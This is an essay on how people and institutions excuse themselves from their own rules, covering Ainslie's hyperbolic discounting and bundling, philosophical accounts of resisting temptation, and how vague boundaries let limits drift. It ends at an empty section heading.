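# Rationalized exceptions: how people and institutions escape their own rules by reclassifying the case

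## Why people make rules for themselves

A personal rule is a policy that a person adopts for a whole class of choices to resist temptation in each of them. Never drinking alone is a personal rule, and so is putting a tenth of every paycheck into savings. Institutions bind themselves in much the same way. Governments set ceilings on their own debt, and some AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Often nobody outside enforces the rule, so whoever made it also applies it, usually when breaking it is most tempting.

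A dieter who gives in and eats cake at a wedding can admit that she broke her diet, or she can decide that wedding cake does not count, so that the diet still looks intact. Either way, she wants on Saturday what she sincerely planned on Monday to refuse. Any account of personal rules has to begin with that change in what she wants.

### Temptation as a change of preference

Drinkers and overspenders mostly know what is coming, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their lapses. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, treats an impulse as a temporary preference for an option that the person normally ranks lower, although she has learned nothing new about it. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), an economics paper, takes its standard example from his earlier work. Most adults report that they would rather have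 $50 at once than $100 in two years, yet almost none prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Both choices have the same two-year wait between payments and differ only in how far away the first payment is.

Ainslie explains such reversals by the way value falls with delay. The usual formula, which the psychologist James Mazur published in 1987, is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is what a reward is worth to the person now, A is what it would be worth if it came immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience, so value falls faster when k is larger. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting because the graph of the formula is a hyperbola. Value drops steeply at first, then levels off as the delay grows.

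If k = 1 per day, a person offered 60 now or 100 tomorrow values the 60 at its full 60 and the 100 at 100 / (1 + 1), or 50, so she takes the 60. Five days earlier, with the rewards five and six days away, she would have valued the 60 at 60 / 6, or 10, and the 100 at 100 / 7, or 14.29. She would have planned to wait for the 100 until half a day before the 60 became available, when her preference would have switched to the 60. Economists call this switch a preference reversal.

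Standard economic theory assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value for each day of delay. This rules out a change of preference as the rewards get closer. Someone who halves the value of a reward for each day of delay values 100 tomorrow at 50 today, so she takes 60 today instead. She would have made the same choice five days or five years ahead, because the ratio between the two values is always six to five. She is impatient but consistent, so she has no use for a rule.

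A person who does expect to switch can act beforehand. In one of Ainslie's experiments, some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to remove a small, immediate portion of food from a later choice, leaving the larger, delayed portion. Shoppers do something similar when they buy tempting goods in small packets at a higher price. These devices remove the temptation or make it more expensive, but a personal rule does neither. The person can still take the 60, so the rule can help only if it changes what she thinks she is choosing between.

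### Five choices instead of one

Suppose she faces the same choice every five days. The table shows how much each of the first five choices is worth to her today, with k still at 1 per day.

| Day of the choice | Taking 60 that day | Waiting a day for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 60.00 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 8.33 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.88 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| All five | 82.06 | 83.05 |

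Taken alone, the 60 today is worth 10 units more to her than waiting. On each later occasion, waiting is worth more from today's standpoint because both rewards are distant, and these four advantages total 10.99. So if she has to pick one policy for all five occasions, she will pick waiting, which is worth 83.05 against 82.06 for always taking the 60, even though the first 60 is available immediately. Bundling means treating today's choice as settling a series of similar future choices, so that the whole series is at stake now.

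The margin in this example is small and depends on how far ahead she looks. Over four choices, the smaller rewards are still worth more, 79.20 to 78.50. If the tempting reward rises from 60 to 65, she must consider a series of at least twelve choices before waiting is worth more. A stronger temptation requires a longer series, which may be one reason people state their resolutions in terms of "always" and "never".

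Bundling does not change the exponential discounter's preference, because her ratio of six to five holds for every pair and therefore for any sum of pairs. The hyperbolic curve, however, flattens out at long delays, so distant rewards keep enough value to add up. Ainslie illustrates this with rewards of 10 units each, spaced ten time units apart, with the nearest reward valued at 1 on both curves. Four rewards total 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one. With ten rewards, the exponential total is still 1.11, but the hyperbolic total is 3.08.

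Rats show the effect too. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso describe their experiment in which eight rats chose between some sugar water immediately and a larger amount three seconds later. When a single choice fixed the reward for three trials in a row, all eight tolerated more delay than when they chose separately for each trial.

The human evidence took longer to become convincing. In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, first with money and then with slices of pizza. Students who had to settle all five at the outset chose the larger rewards more often than students who decided each time. A third group also decided each time, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience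 fell in between. This result is the most relevant to personal rules, because only a suggestion bound those students. However, in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) judged the methods of this study, and of a follow-up that Ainslie himself had co-written, too weak to establish bundling in people. They ran a new laboratory test with real money, designed to separate bundling from advance commitment and from the possibility that people discount larger sums differently, and found strong support for bundling.

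### A bargain with later selves

Outside a laboratory, though, nobody ties the five choices together. The person decides only about today, and she finds a plan to take the 60 now and wait on every later occasion more attractive than either column of the table. A resolution does not rule that plan out, because she can adopt it again next week, so something has to connect today's choice to the later ones.

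Ainslie proposes that the connection is a prediction. The person knows that her preferences shift, so she cannot decide now what she will do in five days. Her best guide is what she does in the same situation today. If she waits, she has reason to expect that she will wait again. If she takes the 60, she has reason to expect that she will keep doing so and to doubt that she will get the larger rewards she was counting on. Today's choice becomes a precedent, a past decision that she will treat as evidence of how similar cases will go.

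Ainslie compares this to bargaining, specifically to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better in any single round by defecting. If the rounds go on, the players can keep cooperating without a contract or a judge, because each expects to lose the other's cooperation later by defecting now. Ainslie sees the same structure in one person at successive times. On each occasion, she would like to take the smaller reward now and have her later selves wait. She needs a line that separates cooperation from defection. Ainslie calls such lines personal rules.

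Ainslie and Monterosso acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because a later self cannot punish an earlier one. In their account, a loss of confidence takes the place of punishment. If a recovering alcoholic drinks tonight, tomorrow she will have less reason to believe she will stay sober, and without that belief she has less reason to refuse the next drink.

In the example, the four later occasions are worth 33.05 to her today if she expects to wait each time, but 22.06 if a lapse convinces her that she will always take the smaller reward. She gains 10 from the lapse but loses 10.99 in the value of the later occasions. One lapse can therefore endanger a long series even when the act itself does almost no harm, as with a single cigarette or a single skipped run.

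Ainslie and Monterosso support the point with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. Refusing it seems pointless if an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, and unnecessary if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. She has a reason to abstain only if her future is open, and they conclude that the cigarette matters as a precedent rather than for any physical effect on her later choices. The story does not fully support that conclusion. Fixing the future also removes any effect of today's nicotine on tomorrow's craving, so the story cannot separate that effect from the effect of precedent. It does show that the reason for refusing lies in the later cigarettes. The experiment in which students became more patient after a mere suggestion would be better evidence for the claim about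 precedent if it were sounder. Ainslie and Monterosso doubt that controlled experiments can capture a process in which a person's prediction of her own behavior feeds back into that behavior.

This view competes with a more familiar one, on which willpower is like a muscle that tires with use and grows with exercise. Ainslie objects that a muscle should work about equally well against smoking and overeating, and for most people willpower does not. He also cites a finding that people who merely expect a demanding task show the same drop in self-control as people who have just done one, which is hard to explain by exhaustion. And Orthodox Jewish smokers, who never smoke on the Sabbath, report that abstaining that day takes little effort, though they smoke during the rest of the week. On his account, a secure enough rule leaves nothing to struggle with. Massin and Gauchot (2021) disagree in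 *Resolve is always effortful*. They accept his distinction between suppressing an urge and keeping a resolution, but hold that both take effort and that the apparently easy cases are habits formed by earlier resolve. That seems a fair description of the smokers on the Sabbath, and it does not change the arithmetic of bundling.

### How far the argument depends on the curve

The more serious challenge is that much of the evidence for the hyperbola may reflect trouble with the calculation rather than a taste for early rewards, as Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) suspected in *Complexity and Time*. They had 500 people value, in random order, both delayed payments and matching payments with no delay. In place of "$50 in 12 months", for example, a participant might value $50 shrunk by 4 percent twelve times and paid immediately. The correct answers to this task follow an exponential curve, but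 people's answers were about as hyperbolic as their valuations of delayed payments. They marked the money down too much after a few shrinkings and too little after many. Their valuations in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34.

Some of the reversal remained under this treatment. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, keeping the gap between them fixed, people became more patient, by about three to four percentage points of implied annual discounting. The shrinking task produced no such gain, so arithmetic errors do not explain the change. This is a true preference reversal of the kind in the $50 and $100 example, but it is much smaller than the overall shape of the curve had led researchers to expect. The rewards were money and food-delivery vouchers, and the results may well be different for a craving for nicotine.

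Bundling can work even if discount curves are not exactly hyperbolic. Many economists prefer a simpler model, due to David Laibson, in which a person discounts everything that is not immediate by one fixed factor and discounts exponentially after that. Suppose the factor is one half and there is no further discounting. Tomorrow's 100 is again worth 50 and loses to 60 now. Over just two choices, however, always waiting is worth 100 (50 + 50) and never waiting is worth 90 (60 + 30). Ainslie grants that bundling can work in this model, but only for someone who already discounts the distant future only slightly, and he thinks people come to do that through self-control in the first place. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* adds that discount rates that vary at random can also produce the reversals. The case for personal rules requires only that preferences switch when a temptation is close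 and that, seen from today, the gains from waiting in later choices are large enough to outweigh it.

It also requires that today's choice belong to the same series as the four later ones, which no discount curve can establish. The 10.99 that holds the person back comes entirely from those later choices, and otherwise has no bearing on today's decision. The table assumes this by listing five identical choices five days apart. Real occasions differ in many ways, and the person who wants the 60 also decides which differences matter. If she concludes that today is a different kind of case, the later choices keep their value whatever she does now, and she is back to comparing 60 with 50.

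## What a rationalized exception is

A rationalized exception is a judgment that the present case falls outside a rule, reached because the decision-maker wants what the rule forbids. She may be sincere. Her wish makes some difference between this case and others look important, and without the wish she would have treated them alike. Some cases really do fall outside the rule, so whether she is rationalizing depends on how she reached the judgment.

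### One glass of champagne

A man who drank too much last year makes a rule in January not to drink alcohol. At his sister's wedding in June, a waiter hands him a glass of champagne for the toast.

He might drink it and admit to himself that he has broken his rule. This is an open breach. The rule still stands, but he has failed to keep it once, which gives him some reason to trust himself less at the next party.

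He might instead decide that the rule was too strict and that from now on he will drink at weddings but nowhere else. That is a rule revision, because it changes the rule for all later cases. A wish for champagne can distort a revision too, but he can at least see what he has given up, because he knows he has also decided to drink at his cousin's wedding in August.

In a different version of the story, he is the groom at a Jewish wedding, and the ceremony includes a sip of wine from a shared cup. Taking the sip would be a genuine exception, a case the rule should not cover, for reasons that would hold even if nobody were tempted. He adopted the rule to stop long evenings of drinking, and a groom who hated the taste of wine would have just as good a reason to take the sip. But if a single mouthful has set him drinking before, the rule's purpose does extend to the cup, and he should ask for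 grape juice.

If the waiter at his sister's wedding tells him that the glass holds nonalcoholic sparkling wine, and he believes it and drinks, he has made an honest mistake. Such mistakes do not favor his desire to drink. On another evening he will turn down a harmless glass of juice because it looks like punch.

The rationalized exception needs none of these circumstances. He knows that the glass holds champagne, remembers his rule, and has no plan to change it. But he tells himself that a toast is a ceremony, that drinking to his sister is different from ordinary drinking, and that he had the pub in mind when he made the rule in January. He empties the glass and still counts his record as clean. He did not think of this distinction in January, and he probably would not have thought of it in June if the toast had been in a liqueur he disliked.

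A judgment can be rationalized and still be right. A groom who has craved wine all week may use the ceremony as an excuse to drink, and the ceremonial sip may still fall outside his rule. Calling an exception "rationalized" describes how someone reached the judgment, not whether the exception is genuine. So evidence of wishful reasoning does not settle whether an exception was justified, and even when there are good reasons for one, the person may have made it for other reasons.

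### The value of "just this once"

For the woman who chose every five days between 60 now and 100 a day later, keeping her rule was worth 83.05 today and dropping it was worth 82.06. An exemption gives her the plan she preferred to both, which is to take the 60 today and wait on each of the four later occasions. That plan is worth 60 + 33.05, or 93.05. Whenever the tempting reward is worth more today than waiting, taking it is worth more than keeping the rule, provided the later choices stay the same. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, writes that a plan that permits the immediate reward "will always win".

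She cannot be sure, however, that the four later waits will happen. Let p be the chance that exempting today does not undo her later restraint. To keep the sum simple, assume that otherwise her restraint collapses completely and she takes the smaller reward every time. Exempting is then worth

93.05p + 82.06(1 − p)

and this exceeds 83.05 once p is greater than 0.99 / 10.99, or about 0.09. She does not have to believe her own excuse. One chance in eleven that it will do no damage is enough.

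More choices in the series put more at risk, while the gain from exempting today stays at 10.

| Choices in the series | Keeping the rule | Exempting today only, if restraint survives | Dropping the rule | Exempting beats keeping once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.05 | 93.05 | 82.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 97.09 | 107.09 | 90.74 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 111.04 | 121.04 | 99.24 | 0.54 |

The protection grows slowly as more choices are at stake. Even with twenty at stake, she will exempt herself if she thinks she is slightly more likely than not to keep restraining herself afterward.

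All of this is only an illustration. Nobody measured p, real restraint can weaken without collapsing, and the threshold is very sensitive to the discount curve. In Laibson's simpler model, with everything that is not immediate counted at half its value, five choices give 250 for keeping the rule, 260 for exempting and 180 for dropping it, and p has to exceed 0.875. Some economists reject the premise of hyperbolic discounting. Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, argue that people in many experiments doubted that the later payment would arrive. In one study they cite, discount rates were on average 28 percentage points higher when the earlier payment was immediate than when both payments were delayed. Ainslie, replying to his critics in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), called the evidence for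 hyperbolic discounting overwhelming. The dispute affects how high the threshold lies, but not why an exemption attracts someone who is tempted now and confident about later.

The same formula applies to an open breach, since a person can also break a rule, admit it and then go back to keeping it, but p differs. If she thinks her restraint has a 5 percent chance of surviving an admitted breach, breaching is worth 82.61 and she keeps the rule. If she thinks it has a 50 percent chance of surviving a reclassified case, taking the same 60 is worth 87.55 in total, and she takes it. The exemption is more tempting than the open breach to the extent that she expects it to do less damage to her confidence.

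There is some psychological reason to think people do expect this. Ainslie quotes the social psychologist Kentaro Fujita, who holds that people focused on what is distinctive about a situation are less likely to consider the broader implications of what they do. They do not see the act as a failure of self-control. The wedding guest has nothing to explain to himself the next morning, whereas a man who drank the same glass and admitted he was breaking his rule would.

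### If every case is special

But the woman can make the same argument again in five days. If she again looks ahead over five choices, every number in the first row of the table will be the same, and she will again gain by exempting the current day. If she accepts the argument each time, she will always take the smaller reward, which is the policy she ranked lowest, without ever having chosen that policy.

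The same problem threatens Ainslie's whole account, because each self can always call its own case special. No two evenings are alike, so a person who looks for a difference will find one, and a rule can't restrain her if she can release herself from it whenever she likes.

Ainslie's account contains a reply. He holds that a smoker can change the terms of her bargain with later selves even at the moment of choice, for instance to allow a cigarette on her birthday, as long as she can tell such exceptions from "excuses that would be too common". A birthday comes once a year, but a smoker who lets herself off because she has had a hard day will have the same excuse every week, and she can predict that she will use it again. The excuse then becomes a precedent, p falls toward zero, and the exemption helps her no more than an open breach would.

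This is a good answer to the claim that a rule restrains nothing. A person who predicts her own behavior honestly cannot exempt herself whenever she likes, because she knows what that would amount to. This explains why people at least sometimes keep rules that nobody enforces.

It is a weaker answer to the question of what keeps exceptions rare, because with these numbers an excuse has to be very common before it stops being worth making. In the ten-choice series, suppose the excuse would also cover every second occasion after today's, and that she waits on all the others. Giving way on those four occasions loses her 6.67 in today's terms, less than the 10 she gains now, so an excuse that applies half the time is still worth making. The loss exceeds the gain only when the excuse covers something like the next four occasions in a row, which brings the loss to 10.99.

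How common an excuse is also depends on how the person describes it. The wedding guest can truthfully say that his only sister will marry once. He could also say that he let himself drink because the occasion felt important, and such occasions come along all year, even though birthdays, promotions and funerals are each rare. To predict how often he will excuse himself, he has to decide which later occasions resemble this one, and his wish to drink has already influenced that decision. Ainslie's reply therefore works for people who classify their own cases fairly, but it leaves unexplained how anyone manages to do that while tempted.

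In *Shaping your past selves*, a commentary on Ainslie in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Jeanne Peijnenburg (2005) proposed adding to his account that an action can shape past behavior as well as set a precedent for future behavior. On her view, this gives a person further protection against temptation. For example, a drink in June can turn five sober months from the start of a new life into the prelude to a relapse. That thought might stop someone who was about to break his rule openly. It is less likely to stop a man who has decided that toasts do not count, because he still sees the five months as unbroken.

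### Reasons to keep a rule while tempted

The discussion so far has covered what restrains people. Philosophers have asked whether a tempted person has good reason to keep her rule, and their answers have different implications for exemptions.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines a man who likes wine with dinner but also wants to work afterward, and has a policy of drinking only one glass. Halfway through the meal, he would rather have a second glass just this once, though he still prefers a general pattern of one glass to a pattern of two. According to a common view of practical reason, he should follow his preference at the time of action about whether to have the second glass, which makes it puzzling how an earlier policy could outweigh that preference.

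Bratman has two arguments that it can. The first is that the policy organizes the man's thinking and conduct over a long period, while the preference for a second glass concerns only the next few minutes, so the policy has a stronger claim to represent where the man himself stands. The second is about regret. Plans are useful only if people do not keep reopening them, which creates a presumption in favor of a policy already in place. Bratman concedes that a clear preference for something else normally defeats this presumption, and he calls sticking to the policy regardless "policy worship." But if the man knows he will regret the second glass and be glad if he refuses it, the preference loses its authority. Bratman left open whether either argument extends to the shared policy of a group or institution.

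Both arguments are about someone who agrees that his policy applies. The wedding guest thinks his policy doesn't cover toasts, so he sees no conflict to resolve, however much authority the policy has. The prospect of regret might still deter him, but only if he can foresee that he will reject his own distinction in the morning. Ainslie reports that Bratman later allowed a resolute person to redefine her resolution, with the fear of regret as the limit. He adds that one could also call this rationalization.

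In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, temptation affects judgment, so the tempted person both wants the drink and comes to think that drinking it would be best. This fits the wedding guest, who sincerely feels that he has noticed something about toasts. If Holton is right, thinking harder at the time is a poor remedy, because the thinking has itself gone wrong. As Ainslie summarizes it, Holton's advice is to learn which lines of thought lead toward giving in and to turn away from them early, much as Ignatius Loyola told believers to avoid imagining sinful acts.

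A person can follow that advice when deciding whether to keep a rule. It is harder to follow when he is deciding whether the rule applies, because he cannot follow any rule without deciding what it covers. A guest doesn't need to think about whether champagne is covered, so catching himself thinking about it is a warning sign. He does need to think a little about a slice of rum cake, and Holton's method doesn't protect him once he starts.

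Johanna Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that the usual arguments for resisting temptation work even in the easy cases. In her example, someone planning a coffee break would rather watch one episode of a television show than none, and none rather than two. After the first episode, they want a second. If they expect to give in, they will choose not to watch at all, although they prefer one episode to none at every moment. Resolving to stop after one seems to leave them better off throughout.

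The philosopher David Gauthier drew that conclusion. He thought that people should assess their ways of deciding rather than single acts, and he observed that a person who wants to watch a second episode today usually still wants to stop at one tomorrow. Thoma replies that the tempted person would prefer a way of deciding that allows an exception only for today. A higher rule against making exceptions does not help, because she would then prefer that rule with a single exception. Treating similar cases alike is an extra value, which someone who only wants to do well by her present preferences does not need.

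Other writers, including Ainslie, compare resisting temptation to cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, or "time slices". Thoma tests the comparison with two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that her neighbor has finished the field unasked and now expects help in return. If the selves are one agent, she has changed her mind, and sticking to the resolution is like insisting on helping a neighbor who no longer wants help. The comparison works only if the selves are united enough for the promise to count as the later one's own, yet separate enough that her new preferences do not cancel the old ones. Thoma does not see how both could be true.

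Her argument seriously weakens the idea of a bargain, but it does much less to weaken the arithmetic of exemptions, which requires no promise and no duty to an earlier self. The woman with the 60 and the 100 already wants the later rewards, and she takes today's choice as evidence of whether she will get them. She may prefer a future in which only today is exempt, but her preference does not make that future likely. *The will* (2005), another commentary on Ainslie, separates the two ideas in the same way, accepting that present action helps predict later action but rejecting the picture of competing selves.

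Thoma herself suggests that a tempted person's preferences can misrepresent what she cares about. If her underlying concerns favor watching only one episode throughout, then watching a second is a mistake by her own standard, and no theory of cooperation is needed to explain why. On this view, the wedding guest is wrong about what he cares about, as well as about toasts. But the momentary preference can also be the accurate one. In an example Thoma takes from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one in labor. Her request may express what she truly cares about better than her resolution did.

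### Telling a rationalized exception from a genuine one

The most direct check, which follows from the definition, is to ask whether someone who did not want the thing would classify the case the same way. The guest can imagine a toast in the liqueur he dislikes, or he can ask a friend, but he may not imagine it honestly, and the friend is probably tempted too. The check is harder to apply to the woman in labor. Her pain is both the source of the temptation and the best reason for the exception, so imagining the case without the temptation also removes the reason.

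A person can also ask what has changed since she made the rule. Ainslie quotes the philosopher Luca Ferrero's condition that a person should stick to a reasonable plan unless she has acquired "new unanticipated information" that would have undermined the plan at the start. Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne argue along similar lines. The guest clearly fails this test, since he knew in January that people drink champagne at weddings. The woman in labor seems to fail it too, because her resolution was well informed, unless the experience of the pain counts as information that no description could have given her. The test can be too lenient in less dramatic cases, because every evening has details that nobody foresaw, and the tempted person decides whether any of them would have mattered.

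A diary can partly answer Ainslie's question about frequency. If a man finds that he had twelve special occasions in a year, he has some reason to doubt that the thirteenth is special. But frequency is a poor guide to whether an exception is justified. Someone who avoids alcohol but takes an alcohol-based cough medicine every night for a month makes the same exception thirty times, and it may be justified each time.

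Bratman's test of regret requires the guest to predict, while he wants the champagne, how he will feel tomorrow. If he has persuaded himself thoroughly, he will feel no regret at the time or later, so the most successful rationalizations pass the test. People also regret decisions that were right but turned out badly. A mother who had a difficult recovery might regret the epidural even if she wasn't wrong to ask for it.

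A stricter procedure is to revise the rule to include the exemption. The guest writes down "no alcohol, except for toasts" and asks whether he would accept that permanently, including at every office party with a toast. If he wouldn't, he was relying on the exemption to apply only once. But he can write a narrower amendment. He could permanently accept "no alcohol, except at my sister's wedding" because he has only one sister, and it would still let him drink the champagne.

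## Why vague boundaries invite exceptions

The wedding guest had to explain why the toast didn't break his rule, because the glass plainly held alcohol. If he had resolved in January only to "drink moderately", he would have needed no such explanation. Nobody can say which glass at a long party is the first immoderate one, so he could have accepted a third with a clear conscience, and a fourth for much the same reason.

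### What makes a boundary vague

A vague boundary has borderline cases, which competent and honest judges could place on either side. Philosophers usually introduce vagueness with the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version with two premises: a one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child one day is still a child the next. Anyone who applies the second premise often enough must conclude that a person 36,500 days old, or about 100 years, is a child.

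The conclusion is absurd and the first premise is obviously true, so the second premise seems to be false. But in ordinary logic, denying it means accepting that somebody stops being a child from one particular day to the next, which few people can believe.

Philosophers disagree about how to answer this argument. Epistemicists, among them Timothy Williamson, hold that there is such a day but that we cannot know which it is. Supervaluationists think that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false, because we could make the word precise in several acceptable ways that would give different answers. Others allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that each step of the argument introduces a tiny error and the errors add up. A person applying a rule doesn't have to settle this, because on any of these theories, examining the case more closely won't reveal the line.

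Vagueness differs from ambiguity, which a speaker can clear up by saying which meaning she intends. "Child," for example, can mean somebody's offspring or a young person. Choosing the second meaning still doesn't settle how young a person must be to count as a child. If the speaker sets the limit at under eighteen, she has replaced the ordinary word with a more exact one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, but even on that view, a speaker using a vague word has no short list of meanings to choose from.

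A boundary can be arbitrary without being vague. A voting age of eighteen is arbitrary, since seventeen or nineteen would have worked about as well, but it produces almost no borderline cases.

Plain ignorance is harder to distinguish from vagueness. A mother may be unable to tell by looking at her son whether he is obese, but she can check whether his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in meters exceeds 30. That test leaves some cases in doubt because it ignores muscle and bone, but she can then use better ones. A case is vague in the strict sense only if no possible test could settle it. A driver with a broken speedometer does not know whether she is breaking the speed limit, but the limit itself is exact. In practice the two kinds of doubt often occur together, and someone who wants to drive fast can take advantage of either.

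### From a doubtful case to a convenient verdict

The argument that vagueness invites exceptions starts from the premise that a borderline case has two defensible verdicts. People do give both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites 1978 work by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which participants with nothing to gain from the answer disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and were inconsistent in their own judgments.

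The next premise is that if the judge has something to gain, she will tend to pick the verdict that suits her, which psychologists have tested in experiments on ambiguity. She need not lie or overlook anything, because an honest person with nothing to gain might have reached the same verdict.

When a rule's boundary is vague, neither the person making an exception nor an onlooker can point to the moment the rule was broken. Because the person has little to blame themselves for afterward, their restraint is more likely to survive the exception, which makes the exception worth more to them. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) that people regulate themselves less well the more they can distort their memories of what they did or their explanations of why they did it. A vague rule can hide a lapse even when memory is accurate, since a man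 who promised himself to drink moderately can remember having four glasses and still conclude that he kept his promise.

A serious objection to the first premise is that a borderline case has no defensible verdict, so an honest judge should suspend belief. Suppose the owner of a ferry learns that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has learned that she does not know whether it is seaworthy, and she has no license to believe that it is. She cannot simply pick a verdict the way a writer can pick "judgment" or "judgement", where both spellings are correct. Some philosophers resist this view. Diana Raffman points out that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, and takes this as some evidence that nobody ever has to call a case borderline.

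The objection seems right about the ferry, and it also shows where the drinker's reasoning fails. He goes from "nobody can show that this glass is immoderate" to "this glass is moderate", which does not follow. But suspending belief isn't enough, because he must still either drink the wine or put it down, and a resolution to drink moderately includes no instructions for doubtful cases. So a weaker version of the argument still holds. Its first premise need only be that competent people reach both verdicts and that nobody can prove either one wrong.

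He could add an instruction to refuse whenever he is in doubt. That would help, but it is also unclear where doubt begins, just as it is unclear when twilight, the border between day and night, begins. So a man who wants the glass badly enough can decide that he isn't really in doubt.

### How far the boundary can move

Suppose a woman limits herself to 100 a month on eating out. The amount is exact, but "eating out" could include or exclude the taxi home, the wine she took to a friend's dinner, or a sandwich at the station. Let T be the limit, and let w be the largest difference between two honest readings of the same month, here 10. A month that comes to 110 on the strictest reading comes to 100 on the most lenient. If she always takes the most lenient reading, her effective limit rises from T to T + w, or 110 on the strictest reading.

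If she goes back to the original limit every month, she never overspends by more than 10, and if she knows her own habits, she can set the limit at 90 to stay within 100.

She is in more trouble if she judges each month by the last one, because the sorites argument then applies to money as it did to days. Once she has accepted a strict total of 110, she only has to ask whether this month was about the same. A month with a strict total of 120 can honestly pass for 110, so the boundary moves to T + 2w. It moves to 130 the month after, and to T + nw after n months. In ten months it has doubled to 200, although she could honestly describe every month she accepted as much like the one before.

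Most people probably remember the original figure as well as what they got away with recently. Let a be the weight she gives to the last accepted month, with the rest of the weight on the original limit. If the boundary stood at B last month, this month it stands at

T + a(B − T) + w

For any a below 1, it eventually settles at T + w / (1 − a). The table gives the boundary for four people who differ only in a.

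| Month | a = 0 (original limit only) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 (last month only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 115 | 119 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 117.5 | 127.1 | 130 |
| 6 | 110 | 119.7 | 146.9 | 160 |
| 12 | 110 | 120.0 | 171.8 | 220 |
| Eventually | 110 | 120 | 200 | No limit |

A person who gives equal weight to the original limit and to last month never gets past 120. Someone who gives last month a weight of 0.9 drifts toward 200 but is still some way short of it after a year. Only a person who has stopped consulting the original limit drifts forever. If the model is roughly right, remembering where one started matters more than defining every term. Halving w to 5 would halve the overspending in every column where spending levels off. In the last column it would only slow the drift, so the boundary would take twenty months to double.

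These figures are a worst case because they assume she spends right up to the boundary every month and never takes a strict reading. Nobody has measured w or a in real households.

### Going wrong without self-deception

The woman with the restaurant bills biases her readings in her own favor. A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), suggests that even an accurate and honest judge would not be safe.

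A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0, which is off, to 1000. Each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up by one and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, but he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give the money back to return to 0.

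He seems to be right every week. Setting 301, for example, feels the same to him as setting 300 and comes with another $10,000. But he also seems to be right that setting 0 with no money is better than setting 1000 with a fortune. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000. Philosophers and economists call such preferences intransitive.

Most real temptations are less dramatic. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes passing a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, no matter how many he has already eaten or will eat later.

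Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue that the self-torturer is wrong to treat neighboring settings as equally painful. If he described the pain at each setting many times during the trial periods, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent, and the next setting 96 and 4 percent. That would be evidence of a small difference in pain, and somewhere on the dial, they argue, such a difference will outweigh $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that he may care only about how he feels now, and a difference in how often he would use a word is not a difference he feels now. They add the case of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice she faces is identical, so she cannot use the statistics to find a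 point at which she should stop.

The reply is stronger for the smoker than for the self-torturer. The self-torturer will have to live with each setting for years, and so has reason to take even slight evidence of extra pain seriously. But few people keep such statistics on themselves. Someone deciding whether to eat a doughnut can't find the tipping point, even if one exists, so she is in the same position as the self-torturer.

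If the self-torturer goes all the way to 1000, the usual explanation of his mistake is that he should have chosen a stopping point at the start and kept to it. White objects that this leaves out a man who never made a plan but still goes wrong and ends in agony. He proposes to judge the man by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt, whether or not he adopted one. Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the failure in the whole pattern of choices. The man wants a life reasonably free of pain, which is a vague aim, and he can fail at it without any single step ruining it. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that this justifies their proposed changes to the standard theory of rational choice, since the puzzle may be just another instance of the sorites.

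They can all agree that the trouble comes from repetition. If the man were offered only a single choice between settings 300 and 301, he could reasonably take the money. Bundling therefore helps him by making him compare whole series of choices, which lets him see that always advancing is a terrible policy. But never advancing is a poor policy too, since the first few settings would make him a good deal richer without noticeable harm. He should stop somewhere in between, but bundling doesn't determine where.

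His case also limits what anyone can infer from a boundary that has moved a long way. A limit may drift from 100 to 200 because somebody wanted to spend more and read every bill in a way that allowed it, or because somebody judged each small step fairly and never looked at the total.

### Why precision is not enough

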